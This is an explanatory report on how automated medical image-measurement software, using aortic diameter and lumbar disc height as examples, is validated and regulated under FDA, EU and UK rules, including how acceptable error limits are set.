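# Validating AI Image-Measurement Software as a Medical Device

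## What automated image measurement is and what has to be proved

Automated image measurement uses software to measure quantities in medical scans, such as the volume of a brain structure on MRI or the width of an artery on CT. Radiologists read most scans by eye to decide, for example, whether a fracture or a bleed is present. A measurement gives them a value in millimetres or millilitres that they can compare with a treatment threshold or with the same measurement from an earlier scan.

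The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, set out what it expects of such software in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022). The FDA counts a value as quantitative only if differences between values are meaningful. Tumour volume qualifies, but the BI-RADS score (a category that radiologists assign to a mammogram) and the output of a program that sorts scans into "disease" and "no disease" do not.

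The aorta, the body's largest artery, is a good example because an error of a few millimetres in measuring its diameter can determine whether someone has chest surgery. It can bulge into an aneurysm, which usually causes no symptoms until a serious complication such as a rupture. Surgeons therefore operate in advance, and diameter is a major factor in choosing patients. The *2022 ACC/AHA Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Aortic Disease* (Beckman, 2022) gives 55 mm as the usual threshold for aneurysms of the root and ascending aorta (the stretch nearest the heart), and 50 mm for selected patients at experienced centres. Growth of 5 mm in one year is also a reason to operate, as is 3 mm in one year if the patient has a heritable aortic disease.

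### From scan to number

*Fully automated pipeline for measurement of the thoracic aorta* (Katakol, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a typical design. It starts from a CT angiogram, a CT scan taken with contrast dye in the arteries, and rescales it so that every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is a cube of the same size. A neural network then gives each voxel a probability of lying inside the aorta. Voxels above 0.5 form the segmentation, and the program keeps only the largest connected piece. The same network also marks six landmarks, including the centre of the aortic valve.

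The remaining steps use geometry, not machine learning. The program thins the segmentation to a skeleton and takes the shortest path along it between two landmarks as the centreline of the vessel. It then cuts a plane at right angles to the centreline at each of nine standard sites and reports the largest diameter of each cross-section. This takes about 15 seconds on a good laptop, while the human raters in the study needed 24 minutes on average.

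The FDA groups measurement errors by whether they come from the patient, image acquisition or image processing.

The first source of variation from the patient is the heartbeat. Stark and Chang (2025), in *Evaluation of the Differences between Axial and Double Oblique Measurements*, put the aorta at 2 to 3 mm wider when the heart contracts than when it relaxes. *Dynamic Changes in the Aorta During the Cardiac Cycle* found a much smaller effect in 90 patients, a mean change of just under 2% in maximum diameter, which is well below 1 mm in an aorta of ordinary size. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but a scan that isn't timed to the heartbeat captures the aorta at an arbitrary moment. *Assessment of thoracic aorta in different cardiac phases* points out that the result may therefore be the largest diameter, the smallest or something in between.

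Acquisition is how the scanner made the picture. Beckman recommends synchronising CT of the root and ascending aorta with an electrocardiogram, which reduces motion blur. Contrast dye makes it easier to tell the blood from the vessel wall; without it the edge can be hard to find, particularly at the root. Other acquisition factors, according to the FDA, include patient positioning, scanner model, X-ray dose, image noise and the algorithm that reconstructs the picture from raw data.

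People who ask whether the AI is any good are usually thinking of processing errors, some of which come from the geometric rule and not the network. Stark and Chang measured the aorta in 153 patients and found an average diameter of 34.3 mm on the ordinary horizontal slice and 33.9 mm on a plane at right angles to the vessel. The average difference was tiny, but in a strongly curved aorta the horizontal slice can overstate the diameter by several millimetres.

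A segmentation can score well overall and still give a poor diameter. In the test by Katakol and colleagues, the Dice coefficient, a score from 0 to 1 for how far two segmentations overlap, averaged 0.97. It was only 0.85 on the boundary, which is the only part that affects the diameter. The average error in diameter ranged from 0.56 mm in the middle of the ascending aorta to 2.18 mm at the sinotubular junction, where the root meets the ascending part. Errors in single patients can be much larger than the average. At the mid-descending site, the average error was 0.75 mm, but the software was off by 9.3 mm in one patient.

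*Evaluation of clinical performance of artificial intelligence-assisted measurement of thoracic aortic diameter* (Suzuki, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse error. The Tokyo team tested a Siemens prototype on CT scans without contrast. Two radiologists reviewed its output and then measured again by hand. Across 79 patients, their readings differed from the reference by 1.10 mm on average, within the 1.5 mm limit the team had set beforehand. But in a 77-year-old woman who had a pouch-like bulge with a thick clot along its wall, the software picked the wrong place as the widest point, both radiologists followed it, and the result was 14 mm off. The FDA reasons that when a user inspects each result, the user's expertise reasonably mitigates the risk of gross errors. One case does not refute that, but this is the kind of error inspection is supposed to catch.

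### The terms

The FDA uses *measurand* to mean the quantity one intends to measure. "Aortic diameter" is too loose to be a measurand because it doesn't specify whether to include the wall. *Updated 2022 ACC/AHA Guideline Improves Concordance Between TTE and CT* reports both measurements from the same kind of scan in the same 137 patients, most of whom had Marfan syndrome (an inherited disorder that weakens the aorta). At the aortic sinuses, the widest part of the root, the mean width was 43.2 mm from outer edge to outer edge and 42.0 mm from inner edge to inner edge. Beckman recommends inner edges for the root and ascending aorta and outer edges where the wall is diseased, but acknowledges that no convention is widely accepted across types of scan. Practice still varies. Of two papers from the autumn of 2026, *Radiographic phenotyping of healthy and diseased aortas* uses outer walls and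 *Association of the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index with Ascending Aortic Diameter and Dilatation* uses inner edges. If a manufacturer builds a tool on one convention and tests it against the other, the test will show an error of about a millimetre even if the tool works as designed.

A *reference standard* supplies the value that a test treats as correct. The FDA calls this the "reference value", meaning the true or accepted value of the quantity being measured. A phantom, such as a plastic tube machined to 40 mm, has a known width, but the true width of a living patient's aorta is unknown. Katakol and colleagues therefore used the average of three expert raters, and Suzuki and colleagues used manual measurement on scans with contrast. Katakol's raters disagreed with one another. At the sinotubular junction, where the software in that study did worst, their readings had an average standard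 deviation of 1.77 mm, so part of the software's 2.18 mm error there may come from the reference standard.

*Bias* is the systematic difference between the measured value and the true one. If software consistently reads the 40 mm tube as 41 mm, its bias is 1 mm. According to the FDA, bias can be evaluated only where the true value is known. Otherwise, one can evaluate only a systematic difference from the accepted value. In that looser sense, the software of Katakol and colleagues had a bias of 1.38 mm at the sinuses, reading larger than the accepted value.

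*Repeatability* is how closely measurements agree under the same conditions within a short time. A scanner and program that give 41.0, 41.1 and 40.9 mm for the tube within ten minutes have good repeatability, even though the readings are wrong by about a millimetre. A human reader's repeated measurements can differ by several millimetres. In *Feasibility and Validity of a Standardized Protocol for Measuring Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm*, where the aneurysms averaged 59 mm across, the mean difference between one observer's repeated readings of maximum diameter was only 0.45 mm, but the range expected to hold 95% of the differences ran from −5.21 to 4.30 mm.

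*Reproducibility* is agreement between measurements made under different conditions, such as at another site or with another scanner or operator. When two observers measured aneurysms in the same study, the range was −5.39 to 4.73 mm, only slightly wider than for one observer. Most software returns the same number each time it processes the same file, so running a file twice proves very little. An informative test is to scan the patient or phantom again, ideally on a different scanner.

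### Three separate things to prove

*Verification* shows that the developers built the software to its specification. For the simplest tools, the FDA suggests testing with a software phantom, a digital image of simple shapes with known dimensions. If the program measures a 40 mm cylinder as 40 mm, its formulas and user interface probably work correctly. Passing this test does not show that the software can accurately measure a calcified aorta in an elderly patient who moved during the scan.

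*Technical validation* shows that the software's measurements are close enough to the correct values on the kinds of images it will be used on. The FDA calls this "technical performance assessment", and other regulators call it "analytical validation". For fully automated tools, the FDA expects tests on patients' scans, including cases likely to defeat the algorithm, because phantoms simplify anatomy and no user is there to catch a gross error before it reaches the report. Errors like the 14 mm miss in Tokyo are a matter for technical validation, because a program can follow its specification exactly and still put the widest point in the wrong place.

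*Clinical validation* shows that the measurement serves its medical purpose. The FDA's 2022 guidance covers software that measures percent stenosis, the degree to which an artery has narrowed, by dividing one vessel diameter by another. It does not cover linking that percentage to the probability of a cardiac event. Evidence about diameters cannot establish that link without data on patient outcomes.

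The same distinction applies to the aortic example, where "This aorta is 52 mm wide" is a measurement and "This aorta is likely to tear" is a clinical claim. The clinical claim is less certain than the surgical thresholds might suggest because, as Beckman notes, most aortic dissections (tears in the wall) occur in aortas below the size for preventive surgery. Even software that measured without error would therefore place most patients who go on to have a dissection below the surgical threshold.

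Some regulators divide the work differently. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has a framework that national authorities can adopt, in which a clinical evaluation establishes a valid clinical association between the software's output and the patient's condition, then analytical validation, then clinical validation (IMDRF, 2017). It splits the clinical side in two and has no heading for verification. The FDA issued the same text as its own guidance in 2017 and, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), withdrew it on 7 January 2026. The FDA still lists its 2022 guidance on measurement as final, although that guidance refers readers to the withdrawn document on clinical validation. The framework is still used in Europe, where the guidance on clinical evidence for medical software published by the European Commission draws on it.

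### Why "accurate" needs a use

The FDA defines accuracy as closeness of agreement between a result and the accepted reference value. How close the agreement must be depends on how the measurement will be used. *AI-Based screening for thoracic aortic aneurysms in routine breast MRI*, which looks for unsuspected aneurysms on scans taken for another reason, found an average difference of about 1.5 mm between software and radiologists. The radiologists differed from one another by slightly more, and an error of that size hardly matters for finding a grossly enlarged aorta. It matters more when the same tool is used to follow a patient with a heritable aortic disease. If the tool reads 1.5 mm low one year and 1.5 mm high the next, it reports 3 mm of growth in an aorta that has not changed, and 3 mm in a year is enough to bring up surgery. Suzuki and colleagues justified their 1.5 mm limit by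 pointing to much larger changes, such as 5 mm in six months, which is fair for detecting changes of that size but less so for detecting 3 mm in a year. To be testable, a claim of accuracy has to specify the error, the measurement site, the type of scan and the patients, as in "within 1 mm on average in the mid-ascending aorta, on contrast CT with heartbeat timing, in adults with known aneurysms."

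### Who checks

The manufacturer runs most of the tests. In the United States, the FDA reviews them. Its guidance consists of recommendations, so manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. In the European Union, the equivalent work is done by notified bodies, organisations designated to assess devices before they carry the CE mark. The trade guide *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026) reports that most standalone medical software now needs a notified body.

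Some of the checking falls to hospitals, because only they know their own scanners and patients. The FDA expects the instructions to state which checks the user must make, such as whether slice thickness is within range and the image is free of artefacts, and what to do when a check fails. Some hospitals also test a tool themselves, as Suzuki and colleagues did, although their co-authors include Siemens staff and the prototype was not for clinical use. They used one scanner model and excluded anyone who had already had surgery on the thoracic aorta. A hospital that wants software to follow repaired aortas, or that has a different scanner, would need to find other evidence or produce its own.

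## Stating the intended use and finding the rules that apply

A manufacturer's account of what its software is for determines which legal route it must take and most of what it must prove. US law calls this the *intended use* and EU law the *intended purpose*. The manufacturer writes the statement, but FDA staff work out the intended use from all the proposed labelling, meaning any written, printed or graphic matter on the product or supplied with it. The manufacturer must also submit advertisements. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also counts sales material. A company that writes "for measurement only" in the instructions and "find your surgical candidates" in the brochure has made both claims.

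### Writing the statement

Take a tool that measures the discs of the lower back, the cushions between the vertebrae, which tend to lose height as they wear. A workable statement might be:

> The software measures the midpoint height of each of the five lumbar discs, in millimetres, on side-view (sagittal) T2-weighted MRI scans of adults who have not had spinal surgery. A radiologist reviews every measurement and corrects it if necessary before it enters the report. The software does not diagnose disease or recommend treatment.

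"Disc height" alone would be too vague a measurand, because lumbar discs are usually taller at the front than at the back. The statement needs to give the position where the height is measured, the unit, and the levels of the spine.

By excluding patients who have had spinal surgery, the manufacturer avoids having to show that the software works on images containing metal screws, but a surgical clinic then has no evidence for many of the people it wants to follow. Good results on MRI are also weak evidence that the software works on X-rays, because patients lie down for most MRI scans but often stand for spinal X-rays, and X-rays magnify the anatomy.

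The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents physicians and medical physicists, complains that intended-use statements for radiology AI have sometimes failed to distinguish the physicians who rely on the output from other staff who handle it. It suspects that companies that hope to sell to a whole hospital have a reason to be vague, and warns that use by the wrong people can change the device's risk.

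The sentence about the radiologist describes the tool's role in care. If the manufacturer deleted it, the tool would become fully automatic, and the FDA would expect tougher testing. The last sentence of the statement rules out diagnosis and treatment advice, which keeps the product a measuring tool.

### One tool, two claims

If the manufacturer keeps the same code and measurements but sells the product as software that "flags patients for surgery", the measurements are just as accurate, but the manufacturer now has to show that a low disc height identifies people who should have an operation.

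FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) offers a scale for claims like these. For diagnostic devices it has four levels:

1. measuring a physical quantity
2. naming a population or a part of the body
3. naming the clinical use of the measurement, such as diagnosis or screening
4. stating or implying an effect on patients' outcomes

Measuring disc height in adults' lower backs is level 2 at most. Flagging patients for surgery is at least level 3, and arguably level 4, because it implies that the flagged patients would do better with an operation.

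The same guidance describes FDA decisions on real products. The FDA let an ultrasound device for examining soft tissue add a claim about distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves. It decided that the general soft-tissue claim did not cover helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions, since a false negative could delay a biopsy. The case most like the disc tool is a blood test for factor VII, a clotting protein. The FDA accepted the test for people with a known or suspected deficiency, but treated a claim that it predicted stroke as a new use. That use would have extended testing to large numbers of healthy adults, and there was little literature on it.

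The FDA admits there is no clear dividing line here. It also asks whether the medical community already regards the specific use as part of the general one, so the manufacturer of the surgical version could argue that surgeons look at disc height anyway. The manufacturer would need guidelines or published studies to support that.

### Why the wording matters so much in the United States

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to every device. Class II devices also need *special controls*, such as performance standards or specified tests and labelling. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, in which the manufacturer demonstrates safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. A device of a type that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III by default, whatever its risk.

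Most manufacturers get out of class III through a 510(k), by showing that the new device is *substantially equivalent* to a predicate. According to FDA guidance on the 510(k), the statute requires the two devices to have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer can therefore use an older, semi-manual measuring program as the predicate for a neural network if the data support the comparison.

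If the data in a 510(k) are weak, the FDA normally asks for more, and a manufacturer that still fails can submit another 510(k). But if the intended use is new, the FDA stops comparing the device with its predicate and refuses the 510(k), typically without mentioning problems with the performance data in its letter. The device stays in class III, and the manufacturer needs premarket approval or, if the device is eligible, a De Novo classification, which creates a new device type in class I or II. Later manufacturers can then use that device as a predicate.

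A manufacturer should easily find a predicate for the measuring version of the disc tool. The surgical version is harder to match to an existing category. US regulations have a category for triage software, but that software moves urgent scans up the reading queue and does not choose patients for operations. The category for detection and diagnosis software is closer, and a manufacturer might fit into it by claiming that the software identifies severe disc degeneration. The manufacturer would then have to show that clinicians diagnose better with the software than without it. A claim only to select surgical candidates seems better suited to De Novo.

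*Delivery Date AI*, an entry in the consultancy Innolitics' database of FDA decisions, describes a recent example of that route. In February 2026 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that analyses ultrasound images in pregnancy and predicts the delivery date for women who have no reliable estimate. The output is a single value computed from images, like a measurement, but it is a forecast, and the FDA created a separate regulation for the software.

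Some wordings of the intended use fall between the two versions of the disc tool. For example, "Reports disc height and marks values that are low for the patient's age" adds an interpretation but recommends nothing. It is hard to predict how the FDA would treat this wording, so a manufacturer can ask the agency before submitting.

### The US regulations for measurement software

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the device types. All those in the table are class II.

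| Regulation | Software it covers | Performance evidence in the special controls |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Processes images, including segmentation and measurement | None, only voluntary standards for image files and displays |
| 892.2055 | Measures with machine learning and has a change control plan | Objective measures on independent test data, with results for subgroups |
| 892.2060 | Characterises lesions suspicious for cancer | Better performance by readers, plus the software's results alone |
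| 892.2070 | Marks possible abnormalities for the clinician | Better performance by readers, plus the software's results alone |
| 892.2080 | Notifies clinicians of urgent scans | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review |
| 892.2090 | Detects and diagnoses specific findings | Better performance by readers, plus the software's results alone |

Most measurement software reaches the market under 892.2050, "Medical image management and processing system". The regulation covers software whose results go to a trained practitioner for interpretation, and its examples include segmentation and "semi-automated measurements or time-series measurements". In practice, the FDA also uses it for automated tools, under product code QIH (automated radiological image processing software). *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports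 that QIH had 58 new entries in that update of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, more than any other code.

The special controls for 892.2050 are three voluntary standards. DICOM governs how systems store and exchange medical images, JPEG governs compression, and the SMPTE test pattern is used to check displays. None of them covers measurement accuracy, such as whether software reports a 9 mm disc height as 11 mm. A manufacturer's duty to show accuracy comes from the comparison with the predicate and from the FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, which is not binding. The agency can still refuse a 510(k) with poor data, but readers cannot tell from the regulation alone which tests a given product passed.

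The newer 892.2055 is much more explicit. Its special controls require a performance assessment "based on objective performance measures", such as error metrics or the Dice coefficient. The test data "must be independent from data used in training/development" and include enough cases from "important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate performance and its uncertainty in each. The labelling must report those results with confidence intervals and describe situations in which the software may fail.

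These requirements cover software-only devices that use machine learning to produce measurements from radiological images, but only if the design includes planned modifications under a change control plan. Such a plan lets a manufacturer make agreed updates without a new submission. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) lists three health risks for these devices, two of which concern updates: a modification could make the output inaccurate, or users could misunderstand what had changed.

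The regulation came from a single product, Caption Health's software for estimating ejection fraction from ultrasound. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. In January 2022, the FDA cleared a version of the software under 892.2050 (FDA, 2022). That September, the company submitted a De Novo request for software of the same name, and the FDA granted it in February 2023. The new classification has applied since that decision, but the FDA did not add it to the published regulations until 17 June 2026. Devices of this type still need a 510(k).

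A manufacturer that plans no updates to its disc tool can therefore stay under 892.2050 and avoid the binding test requirements. This difference is hard to justify on risk, since an inaccurate disc height does the same harm whether or not the manufacturer plans updates. A hospital could reasonably ask any supplier of measurement software for the evidence that 892.2055 requires.

General guidance on AI may eventually narrow the gap. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices, which also covers test data. The agency had not finalised it by October 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that doing so is among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began that month. Until the guidance is final, the draft only shows what the FDA is thinking.

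### The petition to exempt radiology AI

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that sells radiology AI, asked the FDA to let some manufacturers skip the 510(k). The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists four device types, shown in the last four rows of the table. Measurement software under 892.2050 or 892.2055 is not among them, but the dispute is still relevant to it because it was about whether a company's success with one AI product is evidence for its next.

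A manufacturer with an earlier clearance could have launched further products without FDA review if it monitored them after sale, trained users and published certain information. For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for triage. For the other three types, a clearance under any of them would have been enough, so a company with a cleared lung nodule detector could have launched a breast cancer diagnostic tool without review.

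Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) argues that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and that the country could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033. Its main complaint is that the FDA's evidence requirements don't suit a system that looks for more than 100 findings on one X-ray. The usual reader studies, in which many clinicians read many cases with and without the software, are expensive. The figures come from a company with products to sell, but the complaint about cost is worth taking seriously.

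The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that radiology AI can fail silently, missing a finding without visibly malfunctioning, and that a model's performance depends on its training data, patients and type of scan. Success in mammography is poor evidence of success with lung nodules. RSNA also thought that monitoring after sale was too underdeveloped to replace review before sale.

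The American College of Radiology did not reject the idea outright and made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. One asked for public summaries of each device, because without a 510(k) there would be no public 510(k) summary, the main source of information on these products for anyone outside the company. The College also reported members' fears that the work of checking software would pass to hospitals and practices, many of them small, without payment. Its view on reader studies was closer to Harrison.ai's. It suggested that the FDA could rely more on how the software performs alone if only qualified radiologists use it.

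The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that holding a clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes needed to develop its current device, let alone a future one. As evidence, the FDA cited its own records. Over several years it had put every 510(k) under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis on hold, each time for reasons that included deficiencies in performance testing. In many of those cases the manufacturer already had an authorised product of that kind. The petition also gave the FDA no way to assess each company's plan for monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

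Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the holds, arguing that if experienced companies keep failing, the FDA should reconsider what it expects. The record is consistent with both conclusions. The petition assumed that earlier clearance would predict an acceptable submission, and the record shows that it didn't. But the record doesn't show how many of the held products had real faults, so it can't establish whether the missing tests would have protected patients.

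When the FDA considers an exemption, it asks whether users would readily detect changes that affect safety before those changes cause harm. The petition also argued that radiologists would, because they have the images in front of them. The FDA answered that on a screening mammogram a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. Users can check measurement software more easily, since it can draw the line it measured on the scan. Even so, both radiologists in the Tokyo study of the aorta followed the software to the wrong place.

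### Europe: Rule 11 and the measuring requirements

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the predicate. It sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Rule 11 has separate provisions for software that monitors physiological processes, and it puts all other software in class I.

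The measuring version of the disc tool would normally be in class IIa, and the surgical version is in class IIb under the plain wording of the rule. So in Europe the bolder claim brings a stricter assessment and requires more clinical evidence, while in the United States it can rule out the usual route.

Rule 11 classifies software by the decisions its information supports, so some measurements face stricter classification than others. Aortic diameter helps determine who has chest surgery, so a manufacturer will find class IIa harder to defend for a tool that measures the aorta than for one that measures discs, even if it says the tool only measures. The manufacturer has to justify its choice of class to the notified body.

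Manufacturers nearly always need a notified body, because every device in class IIa or above requires one. Manufacturers of class I devices can usually declare conformity themselves, but if the device has a measuring function, a notified body must examine that function. Some older software can stay on sale until the end of 2028 under transitional terms, and hospitals that build their own tools have a separate exemption.

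Annex I of the Regulation contains the requirements that the evidence must meet. Under section 15, a device with a measuring function must be accurate, precise and stable enough for its intended purpose, the manufacturer must state the limits of accuracy, and the results must be in legal units. Section 17 requires software to be repeatable, reliable and perform in line with its intended use, and its development must include risk management, information security, verification and validation. The manufacturer must also specify the minimum hardware and network that the software needs. The Regulation does not give a permissible error in millimetres, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend one.

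### The AI Act on top

The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, which include medical devices that need assessment by a notified body and the safety components of such devices. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life, and their instructions must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For measurement software, this largely repeats section 15 of the device rules, though "appropriate" is no more precise than that section's "sufficient". These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

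A measuring function built into a scanner may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, narrows the definition of a safety component to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation do not count, even inside a regulated product. A separately sold disc tool can't use this argument, because it is itself the device.

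Device manufacturers objected that they would have to document accuracy, risk management and quality systems under two laws, for a product that a notified body already examines. They wanted medical devices moved to the part of the Act that covers products such as aircraft and cars. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to those products, and its requirements are eventually added through each sector's own legislation.

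The legislators left medical devices under both the AI Act and device law but tried to reduce the duplication. The amendment provides for the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Manufacturers can combine their quality systems, and notified bodies can apply for designation under both laws at once. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the amendment takes effect. That period ends early in 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so a body without AI Act designation by then could delay its clients.

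How much relief this brings depends on decisions the Commission has not yet made for particular products and requirements. A manufacturer starting now would be wise to plan for both laws and not count on an exemption.

The device rules may change as well. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would put some software in a lower class under Rule 11 and move medical devices to the less direct part of the AI Act. The July amendment did not move medical devices there. The existing Rule 11 still applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

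### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that the 2017 Regulation replaced and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Some measurement software that is in class IIa in the EU can therefore be in class I in Britain, where an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, would examine only the measuring function. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said it intends to put more software into higher classes. *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that MHRA officials are also working on rules for generative AI and discussed them with their US counterparts at a conference in Boston in October 2026. For most manufacturers, these rules matter less than Great Britain's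 acceptance of the CE mark. A company that has satisfied an EU notified body does not have to repeat the assessment there, although it must still register the device with the MHRA. Northern Ireland applies the EU Regulation itself.

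## Deciding how much error is acceptable

The law lets the manufacturer decide how much error is acceptable, so reviewers have to judge both whether the limit suits the tool's use and whether the tool met it. Regulators call this limit an *acceptance criterion*, and the manufacturer sets it before the test. The FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging makes this choice the sixth step in a ten-step procedure.

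### The ten steps

1. Define the measuring function, how its output relates to the measurand, and the conditions of use. If a tool accepts only images with pixels smaller than 1 mm, the manufacturer need not test it on coarser ones.
2. Choose a reference standard and performance metrics, such as bias, precision (how closely repeated measurements agree) and linearity (whether readings rise in proportion to the true value).
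3. Characterise the tool under the conditions in its labelling, which means documenting the values it consistently produces.
4. Define the experimental unit, for example the lesion or the patient.
5. Choose the statistical estimates. Examples are the *limits of agreement*, the range that should hold about 95% of the differences between two methods, and the *total deviation index*, the error that a stated share of measurements (say 90%) stay within.
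6. Set the acceptance criteria from the intended use and from restrictions such as minimum image quality.
7. Specify the study design, the data it needs and the plan for the analysis.
8. Collect the data.
9. Run the analysis.
10. Compare the results with the criteria from step 6.

A manufacturer that sees the results before setting an error limit can choose a limit to fit them. Katakol and colleagues found average errors between 0.56 mm and 2.18 mm, depending on the site along the aorta. A company that knew those figures could set a limit of 2.5 mm and pass at every site, or set a limit of 1 mm and claim only the middle of the ascending aorta. Either test would look rigorous in a summary, even though the software could not have failed it.

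The manufacturer learns roughly how the tool performs in step 3 but sets the error limit only in step 6. It needs some of that knowledge, since a limit that no tool can meet is useless, but it could also use it to set the limit just above the error it has already seen. The best protection is a written reason for the limit that would hold whatever the results, together with testing in step 8 on new scans that were not used in step 3.

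The rule also needs to cover the spread of the errors. In *Critical appraisal of multidimensional CT measurements following acute open repair*, the researchers set the largest acceptable difference between two readers in advance. They required both limits of agreement to fall within that range, so a small average difference was not enough by itself.

### What the user can catch

The FDA asks for more evidence as the user does less of the work. With a manual tool, the user places both ends of the measurement line and can see what the software measured. Because the tool depends so heavily on the user, the manufacturer may be unable to set a clinical performance limit. In that case, the instructions should tell users that the tool's performance in any particular clinical use is unknown.

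A semi-automated tool runs some steps out of the user's sight, and the user then inspects and edits the result. An expert will usually notice an outline that has leaked into a neighbouring vein, but the FDA warns that modest errors and small biases may go unnoticed. A diameter that is 1 mm too large puts the edge about half a millimetre too far out on each side, which is less than the width of a typical pixel on a chest CT, so users are unlikely to correct it. The manufacturer therefore has to test the whole process, including the editing, and test the automated steps well enough to show that they work. Otherwise, careful radiologists in a study could hide a poor algorithm by correcting errors that busier ones in a hospital might leave.

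Nobody corrects the measurements of a fully automated tool, so the manufacturer needs strict limits on gross errors as well as small ones. The FDA also wants more information about uncertainty and, generally, a description of the situations in which the output will be wrong but look plausible.

Claims that an automated tool beats manual measurement need a comparison with expert users, and the FDA notes that better reproducibility may not mean better accuracy.

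### Limits that change with size

The FDA gives one example of a limit, for a tool that measures lesions on MRI: bias of less than 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 mm. That allows a bias of up to 0.3 mm for a 3 mm lesion and 2 mm for a 20 mm lesion. A fixed limit of 1 mm would be a third of the width of the smallest lesion but only a twentieth of the largest. The limit also has to suit the quantity being measured, because a 10% overestimate of a round lesion's diameter becomes a 33% overestimate of its volume.

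A percentage error limit suits lesions but not aortas, because 10 per cent of a 55 mm aorta is 5.5 mm, which is more than the gap between the two usual surgical thresholds. The limit for an aortic tool needs to be in millimetres and tightest near the diameters at which surgeons decide whether to operate. It can be looser for an aorta of 35 mm.

The manufacturer should also check the error separately in each part of the size range. A tool that reads 1 mm high in small aortas and 1 mm low in large ones has no average bias if the test set contains equal numbers of both. Most people have normal-sized aortas, so a test set of routine scans can show a small average error even if it includes hardly any patients near 55 mm.

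The FDA does not prescribe how to set the limit on acceptable error. A manufacturer can base it on how much error would change the clinical decision, how much experts disagree with one another, or how well the predicate device performs.

### Starting from the clinical decision

The 55 mm threshold for surgery on the ascending aorta is still current. In *Ascending Aortic Aneurysms*, Oweini, Jolou and colleagues (2025) found it in the guideline that Beckman led and in two from 2024, one by European cardiologists and one by European and American surgeons together.

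Suppose a patient's aorta is really 53 mm wide, and the tool's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the tool has no bias, the 55 mm threshold is one standard deviation above the true width, and about 16% of such patients get a reading of 55 mm or more. With a bias of +1 mm, the readings centre on 54 mm, the threshold is only half a standard deviation away, and the share rises to about 31%.

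If the software has no bias, keeping the share under 5% requires 55 mm to be at least 1.645 standard deviations above 53 mm. The standard deviation can therefore be at most about 1.2 mm, which gives limits of agreement of about ±2.4 mm. The table also includes patients whose aortas have a true width of 57 mm, who could miss an operation because of a low reading.

| Bias | Standard deviation | 53 mm aortas read as 55 mm or more | 57 mm aortas read as under 55 mm |
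|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 mm | 16% | 16% |
| +1 mm | 2.0 mm | 31% | 7% |
| None | 1.2 mm | 5% | 5% |
| +1 mm | 0.6 mm | 5% | Almost none |

Measurement errors in either direction can be fatal. A tool that reads high misses fewer large aneurysms but can lead to unnecessary surgery, while one that reads low can delay treatment until a patient needs emergency surgery. Beckman puts operative mortality on this part of the aorta at 2.2% for planned surgery and 17.2% for emergency surgery.

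No error limit helps a patient whose true measurement is exactly 55 mm, because an unbiased tool reads low half the time. The manufacturer has to choose how far from the threshold a mistake starts to matter (2 mm here) and what share of mistakes is tolerable (5% here). Neither figure comes from a guideline. If the report rounds to whole millimetres, every reading from 54.5 mm upwards appears as 55 mm or more, and the 16% becomes 23%.

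The 1.2 mm also has to cover errors that arise before the software runs. The FDA expects tests under controlled conditions to understate the uncertainty in clinical use. If the heartbeat, positioning and scanner together contribute a standard deviation of 1 mm, the software can contribute only about 0.7 mm, because the variances of independent errors add.

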